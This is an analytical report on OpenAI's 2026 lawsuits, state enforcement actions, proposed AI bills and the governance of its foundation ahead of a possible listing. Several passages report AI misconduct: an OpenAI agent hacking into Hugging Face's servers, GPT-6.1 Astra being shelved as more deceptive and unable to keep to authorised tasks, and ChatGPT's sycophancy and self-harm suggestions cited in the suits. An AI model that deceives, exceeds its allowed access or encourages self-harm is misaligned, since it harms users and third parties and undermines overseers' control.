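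Her distinction nevertheless suits the people suing OpenAI, who have built their cases around features such as memory and sycophancy. Florida's state suit uses the two usual tests for a design defect. The first is whether the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and Florida argues that nobody expects a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm. The second requires the state to show that the design's risks outweigh its benefits, usually by pointing to a safer alternative. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is vague about that alternative. It proposes a chatbot with more safety testing and without the harmful features, but doesn't specify which change would have prevented which injury, as a jury would want to know.

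OpenAI may have supplied some of the missing detail itself in August 2026, when it introduced ChatGPT for Teens with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Courts often keep evidence of later safety improvements from juries so that companies are not afraid to make them. California allows such evidence in strict liability cases, which gives plaintiffs there another reason to want ChatGPT classed as a product.

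Even if OpenAI won that argument, plaintiffs could still sue for negligence, which requires proof that OpenAI was careless but not that ChatGPT is a product. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms.

### Whose words are ChatGPT's?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason people can rarely sue Facebook over what another user posts. The protection does not cover content that the service helped create.

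OpenAI raised Section 230 in its answer to the Raines' complaint. Its best argument is that ChatGPT responds to what users type, using patterns it learned from other people's writing. That may be persuasive when ChatGPT quotes a webpage, but it is much less persuasive when the model composes advice that no other person wrote, which is what most of the injury suits are about. No known decision in these cases addresses Section 230.

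OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University in April 2025 told a federal court that it does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Conway was not ready in 2025 to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A higher court could disagree, since people have a right to receive information as well as to express it. The defence would be weaker against claims about how OpenAI advertised ChatGPT, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising.

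### Proving what caused a death

American courts traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own choice, so they did not consider a defendant's negligence the legal cause of the death. Since 1960, California has made an exception that lets a family win a negligence case if the defendant caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to die. If the person could have resisted the impulse, the negligent defendant is not liable.

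Families suing OpenAI therefore have to reconstruct the user's state of mind. ChatGPT's logs give them unusually detailed evidence of what it wrote and when, but the same logs also help OpenAI. In the Raine case, the parents can point to passages they say encouraged their son, and OpenAI can point to more than 100 times ChatGPT suggested he get help. Psychiatrists would also have to consider his earlier suicidal thoughts and the other influences on him. The hardest question is what would have happened if ChatGPT had ended the conversation or alerted his parents.

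In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, its present 1.2 billion weekly users would include about 1.8 million such people. With so many users already in crisis, some would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on them, so a death after a conversation does not prove that the conversation caused it. But the estimate also makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that it did not foresee suicidal people using its product.

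The shooting cases seek to hold OpenAI liable for harm from crimes that ChatGPT users committed. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the Florida State gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence may be harder to use in the lawsuit that British Columbia, Canada, filed in September 2026 over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, because OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months before the attack but had not told the police.

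### Why the states have less to prove

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accuses the company of knowingly releasing a dangerous product and hiding the risks, Fortune (2026) reported. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, a claim over harm to the community as a whole. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the state cites the death of Adam Raine, a Californian, as an example of the danger to minors.

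Attorneys general from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October. They filed separately but share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They rely chiefly on consumer protection laws, under which a state can generally win by proving deception, without showing that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Section 230 also gives OpenAI little protection against this accusation, because the company wrote its own marketing.

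Florida quotes OpenAI's marketing claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which a court can test against evidence of how the product behaved. OpenAI's description of safety as core to its mission is harder to prove false. The eight states also allege that OpenAI's nonprofit status, which Bernard and Hendrix describe as "largely abandoned", was part of a false appearance of safety. OpenAI can answer that the foundation still appoints the company's directors, but the allegation means courts may examine its nonprofit claims again despite Musk's defeat.

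OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for all AI companies. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of a report in the newsletter Platformer, predicts that OpenAI will also argue that people who came to harm were in crisis before they opened ChatGPT. That argument would work better against the families than against a state that only has to prove that OpenAI made a misleading statement.

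The coalition has only eight attorneys general so far, all but one of them Republicans, whereas 42 from both parties sued Meta in 2023. More states could sue, because 42 states led by New York are investigating OpenAI over safety and privacy. Florida also opened a criminal investigation in April 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). California and Delaware, whose attorneys general oversee the foundation as a charity, are not among the nine states that have sued.

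### Penalties for each violation

Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. "Wilful" has a broad meaning here, covering a company that should have known its conduct was deceptive or unfair. The total depends mostly on what a judge counts as one violation, as these illustrative figures show:

| What counts as one violation | Assumed number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
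| Each misleading post or advertisement | 100 | $1 million |
| Each Florida user under 13 | 30,000 | $300 million |
| Each Florida user | 2 million | $20 billion |

The assumed numbers of users fit Florida's claims that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13. The top figure is unrealistic because judges can set penalties below the maximum and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. But the middle figure has a precedent in New Mexico, where a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children. In August 2026, a judge added $567 million in other relief, bringing the total to $942 million.

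Meta agreed that month to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state. A settlement of that size would equal about 1.4% of the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI sought in October, which investors could absorb. Paying it in cash would be harder for OpenAI, because $18 billion is about four months of its operating losses at the third-quarter rate.

Florida has also sued the foundation and Altman personally. The state argues that the foundation is answerable in Florida because it governs the whole organisation and sets its safety mission. If that argument succeeds, the control that OpenAI presents as a safeguard for the public would also expose its charitable foundation to damages.

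### Orders about children and new models

A court order could cost OpenAI more than a fine would. In its June complaint, Florida asked for fairly ordinary orders that would require OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and to get parents' verifiable consent before collecting data from children under 13. A private class action, filed in federal court in October, also concerns children's data.

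In September a federal judge sent Florida's case against OpenAI and Altman back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later Attorney General Uthmeier requested a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails set by a third party (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the request.

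The June complaint did not specifically ask for limits on developing models, which weakens the request because judges normally use a temporary order to protect the relief a plaintiff might win at the end. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, reports that the state justified the request with incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked into other organisations' servers. Those incidents may be good reasons for regulation, but they have little to do with whether OpenAI misled parents in Florida.

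An order limited to minors is more likely. OpenAI would have to determine users' ages more reliably, and some adults might leave if they had to prove theirs. ChatGPT for Teens gives OpenAI an argument against such an order, because courts issue injunctions to prevent future harm, but it does not protect the company from penalties for what happened earlier. The monitoring group Common Sense Media found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

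The broadest request comes from the October suits, in which some of the states want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values, Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports. No accepted test could show that, so the order might amount to a ban. A state judge would probably hesitate to impose it in a case about consumer deception. Like Musk's request to reverse the restructuring, the request is unlikely to succeed but would greatly damage the company if it did.

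### What OpenAI has admitted

The states' best-established allegation concerns a July 2026 incident in which one of OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The states rely on OpenAI's admissions about the incident, and Iowa has added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. OpenAI says it is reviewing its "misaligned models" and has found nothing else close to the July incident.

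The break-in happened, but it is not settled whether it violated any consumer's rights in Iowa. Idaho goes much further, accusing OpenAI of creating "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", which would be extremely difficult to prove in court. In the private cases, people died and the logs may show what ChatGPT wrote, but OpenAI's legal responsibility remains an allegation.

An S-1 has to cover both the risk of liability for users' deaths and the risk of break-ins by OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI could truthfully tell investors that no court has held it liable for a user's death, but it could not describe a break-in that one of its agents has already carried out as something that might happen, because presenting a past event as a hypothetical risk can mislead investors.

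### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

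The direct cost was probably modest. OpenAI kept selling its existing models and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. But the decision showed that a safety test can delay a product launch, and OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. OpenAI has told investors to expect its revenue to triple in 2027, and many such delays would make that harder to achieve, particularly if a rival releases its own model on time. Altman had already given safety as a reason not to list in 2026.

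OpenAI's lawyers can cite the shelved model as evidence that the company puts safety first, but the states' lawyers can ask for the test results and look for similar problems in models that OpenAI released. After a listing, shareholders could do the same if the share price fell, so OpenAI has reason to be careful about any general assurance of safety.

### Bills that could block a release

So far OpenAI has mostly been able to decide for itself when a model is safe enough to sell. Three proposals before the US Congress would change that. The AI policy publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so none would end the nine states' suits.

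Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would affect OpenAI's sales most directly, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast models' capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

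None of the three is law. Transformer judged that the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 elections made strong legislation more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders that month that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Timing also favours OpenAI, because most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in March 2027, those rules would not apply until September 2028. By then OpenAI expects to have been a public company for more than a year, and its shareholders would bear the cost of any release the government blocked.

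## The foundation and the company after the trial

The OpenAI Foundation can formally block the release of a dangerous model through its safety committee, a power the bills before Congress would also give the US government. The foundation still appoints the company's directors too, but it is less clear whether it would ever use its powers against the company's wishes. Its stake has roughly doubled in value since the restructuring, although it has fallen from 26% of the company to about 22%.

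### A smaller share of a more valuable company

The last percentage that OpenAI is known to have published is the 26% of October 2025. The foundation's percentage has fallen since then because the company has sold new shares to other investors. The March 2026 funding round valued the company at $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after it. If the foundation bought nothing in that round, its stake fell to:

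26% × $730 billion ÷ $852 billion = 22.3%

Rounding could explain the small difference from an unofficial figure of 22.5%. The table extends the calculation through the autumn funding round and a hypothetical listing that raises $50 billion. It excludes shares issued to employees, which would lower the percentages slightly further.

| Event | Value of the company, including new money | Foundation's stake | Value of the stake |
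|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring, October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| Funding round, March 2026 | $852 billion | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| Autumn 2026 round, if it raises $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | 21.9% | $274 billion |
| Illustrative listing that raises $50 billion | $1.3 trillion | 21.1% | $274 billion |

Selling new shares at a fair price lowers the foundation's percentage but not its wealth, since the company receives cash for them. The foundation loses out only if the company sells shares too cheaply or gives them away. In July, OpenAI discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026). If the company issued new shares for that purpose and received nothing in return, the foundation would lose about $14 billion.

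Other published figures for the foundation's stake differ somewhat. The Miami Herald reported that OpenAI valued it at about $200 billion during the trial, which would be 23.5% of $852 billion. OpenAI may have rounded up, or it may not yet have issued all the shares that investors had agreed to buy. *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* puts the foundation's stake at 27%, worth over $150 billion. The percentage is probably a mistake, because 27% of the company would have been worth $230 billion.

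The foundation's 2025 tax filing gives the most detailed figures. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report, puts the foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. The total made it the country's largest charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. The foundation had started the year with about $14 million.

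### What the warrant could restore

Those rights to further shares are presumably the foundation's warrant, which pays off only if the share price in 2040 is more than ten times its October 2025 level. Judging by the valuations in the table, the price has slightly more than doubled so far, so it would have to rise nearly fivefold from its current level. The company would then be worth about $5.9 trillion, assuming today's number of shares.

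If the warrant works like an ordinary one that the company settles in shares, passing that mark would not bring a large payment at once. The foundation would get nothing at exactly ten times the October 2025 price, half of the maximum number of shares at twenty times, and three-quarters at forty times. To raise its stake from 21.9% back to 26%, it would need new shares equal to about 5.5% of all existing shares, and more if the company issued shares to others in the meantime. Whether the warrant could provide that many depends on the undisclosed maximum. Either way, the warrant would add little to the foundation's control, which comes from its Class N stock.

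### Grants and staff

The foundation has given away very little of its wealth so far. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reports that the foundation announced another $9.5 million in June 2026 through its People-First AI Fund, which supports community nonprofits.

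Its plans are much bigger. The foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, has spoken of $1 billion in 2026. By June the foundation had described a little over half of that:

| Purpose | Amount | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people through AI's economic effects | $250 million | Initial commitment |
| AI resilience, including biosecurity and model safety | Over $130 million | Finalising grants |
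| Life sciences, with a focus on Alzheimer's disease | $100 million | Announced as forthcoming |
| People-First AI Fund | $59.5 million | $9.5 million announced, $50 million planned for later in 2026 |

It is unclear how much of this money has since reached recipients. A slow start is partly excusable, because the foundation had almost no money or grant-making staff until recently and nearly all its wealth is in shares it cannot easily sell. The Chronicle of Philanthropy likewise noted that most of the original $130 billion existed only on paper.

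The law doesn't require the foundation to give its money away quickly either. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar at UCLA, explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity despite its new name. Private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be nearly $14 billion on a $274 billion stake. They also generally can't own more than 20% of a company's voting stock, counting their insiders' holdings. Losing public charity status could therefore force the foundation to sell shares and might threaten its control of the company.

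OpenAI began looking for an executive director for the foundation in March 2026 and had not named one by late June. Several people hired below that level came from the company. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the AI resilience programme. Anna Makanju, who leads work on AI for nonprofits, used to run OpenAI's global policy. Jeff Arnold, the director of operations, was an early OpenAI employee. But Jacob Trefethen, the head of life sciences, came from Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker, where he directed more than $500 million in science and health grants.

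Zaremba's background makes him well qualified to judge research on AI risks, but it may also make him less willing to fund work that embarrasses OpenAI. Once the foundation publishes its list of grants, it should be easier to tell whether that is a problem.

### The board and its safety committee

The two boards overlapped in June 2026 as they had at the restructuring. Seven of the foundation's eight directors, all but Zico Kolter, also had a vote on the company's board. Altman, whom the foundation is supposed to supervise, was one of the seven. Adam D'Angelo was the only director left from the board that dismissed Altman in 2023.

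OpenAI had promised that a second director would leave the company's board within a year of the restructuring. That deadline passed on 28 October 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone has left. Keeping the promise would not change the balance much. If the eight people stayed the same, six would still sit on both boards and could outvote the other two.

OpenAI presents the overlap between the foundation's and the company's boards as deliberate. Its structure page says that shared directors keep the mission and the business together and "avoid fragmented governance". That concern is reasonable, since the 2023 crisis nearly broke up the organisation, but the overlap also weakens the foundation's oversight.

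The safety committee has the same problem. Two of its members, D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, also vote on the company's board. The committee is not publicly known to have delayed a model or required changes to one since the restructuring. It had an obvious opportunity in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company's safety chief explained that decision, and the committee's role, if any, is unknown.

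The absence of public orders from the committee is hard to interpret. An effective committee might settle most disputes before it needs to issue an order, and the company might hold back a model because it expects the committee to object. But the public record would look the same if the committee never challenged anyone.

### Who can still challenge the structure

The verdict settled when Musk should have sued, but not whether OpenAI's structure is lawful. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the officials best placed to raise that question.

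California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can go to court to enforce the commitments OpenAI made in the October 2025 memorandum, such as the second director's move. He also has general powers over charities, which include asking a court to remove a charity's directors or recover its assets. OpenAI argued that Musk was not entitled to request some of these remedies, but that objection would not work against Bonta. The deadline that defeated Musk would not stop Bonta either, because California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. He could challenge the restructuring until 2035 and Microsoft's $10 billion investment until early 2033.

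Bonta's office confirmed in reply to a public records request that it had an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). The investigation's subject and progress are unknown. Agencies often cite open investigations when they decline to release documents, so the reply does not show that a lawsuit is near. Neither Bonta nor Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, is known to have sued OpenAI over the restructuring.

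Bracy belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups. In May, during the trial, the coalition asked Bonta to reopen his deal with OpenAI. It wanted him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before a listing, and to check whether the foundation was keeping its commitments and was protected against conflicts of interest.

Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) sets out the grounds for the request. The coalition thought the trial evidence showed that OpenAI's leaders judged the structure by what they would gain from it. It also cited text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives as a reason to ask whether Microsoft had picked OpenAI's board. Coalition member Orson Aguilar suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta. This is potentially the most serious accusation, because Bonta's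 agreement depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him. However, the coalition's announcement does not identify a specific false statement.

If a new valuation gave the foundation a larger share of the company, each additional percentage point would cost other shareholders $12.5 billion, assuming the company is worth $1.25 trillion. But Bonta would need a strong reason to reopen the price, since Delaware had its own financial adviser when it reviewed the deal, and investors have put in a great deal of money since.

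Former OpenAI employees have focused on control instead. Fortune contrasted their 2025 letter to the two attorneys general with an earlier one from California nonprofits, which had asked mainly for fair market value. The difference matters for a listing because OpenAI could satisfy the people who care about value by giving the foundation more shares, but that would not satisfy those who want the foundation to be able to stop the company.

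The coalition and a group of state attorneys general have also written to the SEC. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* reported that the attorneys general, whose states' investment funds might buy the shares, asked it in May to scrutinise OpenAI's filings for conflicts of interest and executives' transactions. EyesOnOpenAI went further, asking the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI had fully disclosed its governance risks. The SEC judges whether a company has given investors the facts, not whether its structure is wise, so the letters will probably lead at most to a longer and franker S-1.

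### Is the foundation's control real?

Taylor testified at the trial that the nonprofit's board still controlled the company despite holding a minority of the shares, California Insider reported. OpenAI's case rests on its legal documents, which do give the board control on paper. Taylor also argued that OpenAI was more likely to achieve its mission if it could attract many kinds of investors. In his October 2025 statement, he said the foundation's philanthropic resources would grow as the company succeeded.

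Critics mostly accept that the powers exist but doubt that anyone will use them. Aguilar asked The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Before the restructuring, the consumer group Public Citizen argued that the nonprofit would behave like a corporate foundation serving the business. It wanted the nonprofit dissolved and its assets given to new charities.

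Some of these critics also warn that the foundation has too much power over shareholders. In an article written with Aguilar, Bracy tells investors that the foundation has almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. Public Citizen objected that the arrangement would protect the company from the accountability that shareholders normally impose. Both complaints can be true, because if the foundation's directors side with the company's managers, the foundation's legal powers protect those managers from everyone else.

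The foundation also has a financial reason not to intervene. If its safety committee blocked an important model and the company's shares fell by 10%, the foundation would lose about $27 billion, more than the $25 billion it has pledged to curing diseases and AI resilience. A director who cared about both safety and medical research could find that decision difficult, even without a seat on the company's board.

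The foundation therefore appears to have the powers OpenAI describes, but the company's critics are probably right that the foundation won't use them. Those powers still matter to investors because the directors could change, or an attorney general could persuade a court to replace them, and the new directors would have the same rights.

### What public shareholders could and could not do

Activist investors usually pressure a company by buying shares and campaigning for their own board candidates, but at OpenAI only the foundation can appoint directors. Shareholders would still vote on some matters, such as most mergers.

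Shareholders would also keep their limited right to remove up to a third of the board each year by a two-thirds vote. Because the foundation now holds only about 22% of the shares, the owners of roughly 85% of the rest could reach that threshold without it, compared with about 90% in October 2025. Even if they removed directors, the foundation would choose the replacements.

Stock exchanges normally require a majority of a company's directors to be independent, but they exempt companies in which one holder has more than half of the votes for directors. OpenAI would probably qualify for that exemption. The California memorandum separately requires a majority of independent directors, so OpenAI's promise to the state could protect shareholders better than the exchange's rules.

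The directors' duties would stay the same after a listing, including the rule that they may consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions. Bracy points out that the company's certificate of incorporation does not define "safety and security decisions". A shareholder who lost money because OpenAI cancelled a product might therefore argue that the decision was really commercial, and that the directors should have considered the cost.

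A listing would make it much easier for shareholders to sue OpenAI's directors for failing to balance these interests. Under Delaware law, shareholders who bring such a case against a PBC's directors must together own at least 2% of the shares, which is $25 billion of stock at OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation. Once a company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough. Anyone who wanted OpenAI to take its mission more seriously could also use the lower threshold, so a listing might do more than the restructuring did to let people outside the foundation enforce the mission.

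Winning would still be difficult. The law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal conflict of interest, as long as a sensible person could have approved it. As of mid-2025, no court was known to have held a Delaware PBC liable for neglecting its mission. Investors who challenged the foundation's control itself would have an even weaker case if the S-1 had described that control properly, because they would have bought their shares knowing about it.

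Bracy and Aguilar believe OpenAI would be the first American charity of its type to take a company it controls public. The chocolate maker Hershey is a near precedent, since it has long been listed while a charitable trust for a school holds most of the votes. When the trust tried to sell the company in 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general obtained a court order that stopped it. Hershey's investors have held shares under charitable control for decades, but they learned then that a state official can intervene in a deal that would have made them money.

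### When the foundation could sell its shares

A listing would let the foundation turn a large part of its wealth into cash. The foundation would probably have to wait about six months, because banks usually ask existing owners not to sell straight after an offering. Federal rules also limit how much a controlling shareholder can sell on the open market without registering the sale. In any three months, it can usually sell up to 1% of the company's shares or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater. For OpenAI, 1% would be $12.5 billion, so the rule would hardly restrict the foundation, which planned to spend $1 billion in 2026.

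The foundation would have to sell about 9% of its stake to pay for its full $25 billion commitment. Selling more would protect its grants against a collapse in OpenAI's value. It would also make the safety committee's decisions easier, because the foundation would lose less money if the committee stopped a release.

Bracy notes that the foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the company's directors, because its Class N stock is separate. Public shareholders would then own a company run by people chosen by a charity with no financial stake in it. The foundation's hold on those directors would weaken slightly, since it would have no ordinary shares to vote against their removal. The other shareholders could remove directors with two-thirds of their votes, though still no more than a third of the board a year.

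The foundation may not have to give California advance notice of a sale of ordinary shares, or of a listing that leaves the Class N stock unchanged, because neither is clearly among the changes listed in the memorandum. Bonta may therefore have to rely on his general powers over charities if he wants to object.

### How Anthropic divided control

Anthropic went public in November with a structure that also gives ordinary shareholders very little say. Dina says its filing was published on 26 October. The company divides control between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and its seven co-founders, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026).

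| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The foundation appoints all of them | The trust elects a majority |
| Other shareholder votes | Ordinary shareholders vote, but the foundation can veto some major changes | One share, held through the co-founders' company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything |
| Controlling body's financial interest | The foundation owns about 22% of the company | Trustees may not directly hold company stock |
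| How control could end | The foundation's board gives up the Class N stock | Amendment of the trust's power; for the founders, fewer than three remaining in their company for 90 days |

On paper, Anthropic's trustees look better placed than OpenAI's foundation to make a safety decision that would hurt the share price. The trustees have no company stock to protect and no endowment that depends on the company. OpenAI's foundation has both, and most of its directors also help run the business.

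The founders' voting share makes the comparison less favorable to Anthropic. Its co-founders decide almost every vote except the election of the trust's directors, and they could still do so after giving away 80% of their stock, as each has pledged. Altman has no comparable voting share at OpenAI, so his influence depends on his position and his relations with the board. OpenAI must also meet detailed conditions that two attorneys general negotiated and can enforce. Neither is known to have made a similar agreement with Anthropic.

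Investors nevertheless put more than $100 billion into Anthropic's offering. Their willingness to buy shares with so little voting power suggests the foundation's control would not necessarily deter them from investing in OpenAI. They may still ask for a lower price because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic when it listed, faces an open state investigation and an unresolved dispute over whether it took its business from a charity.
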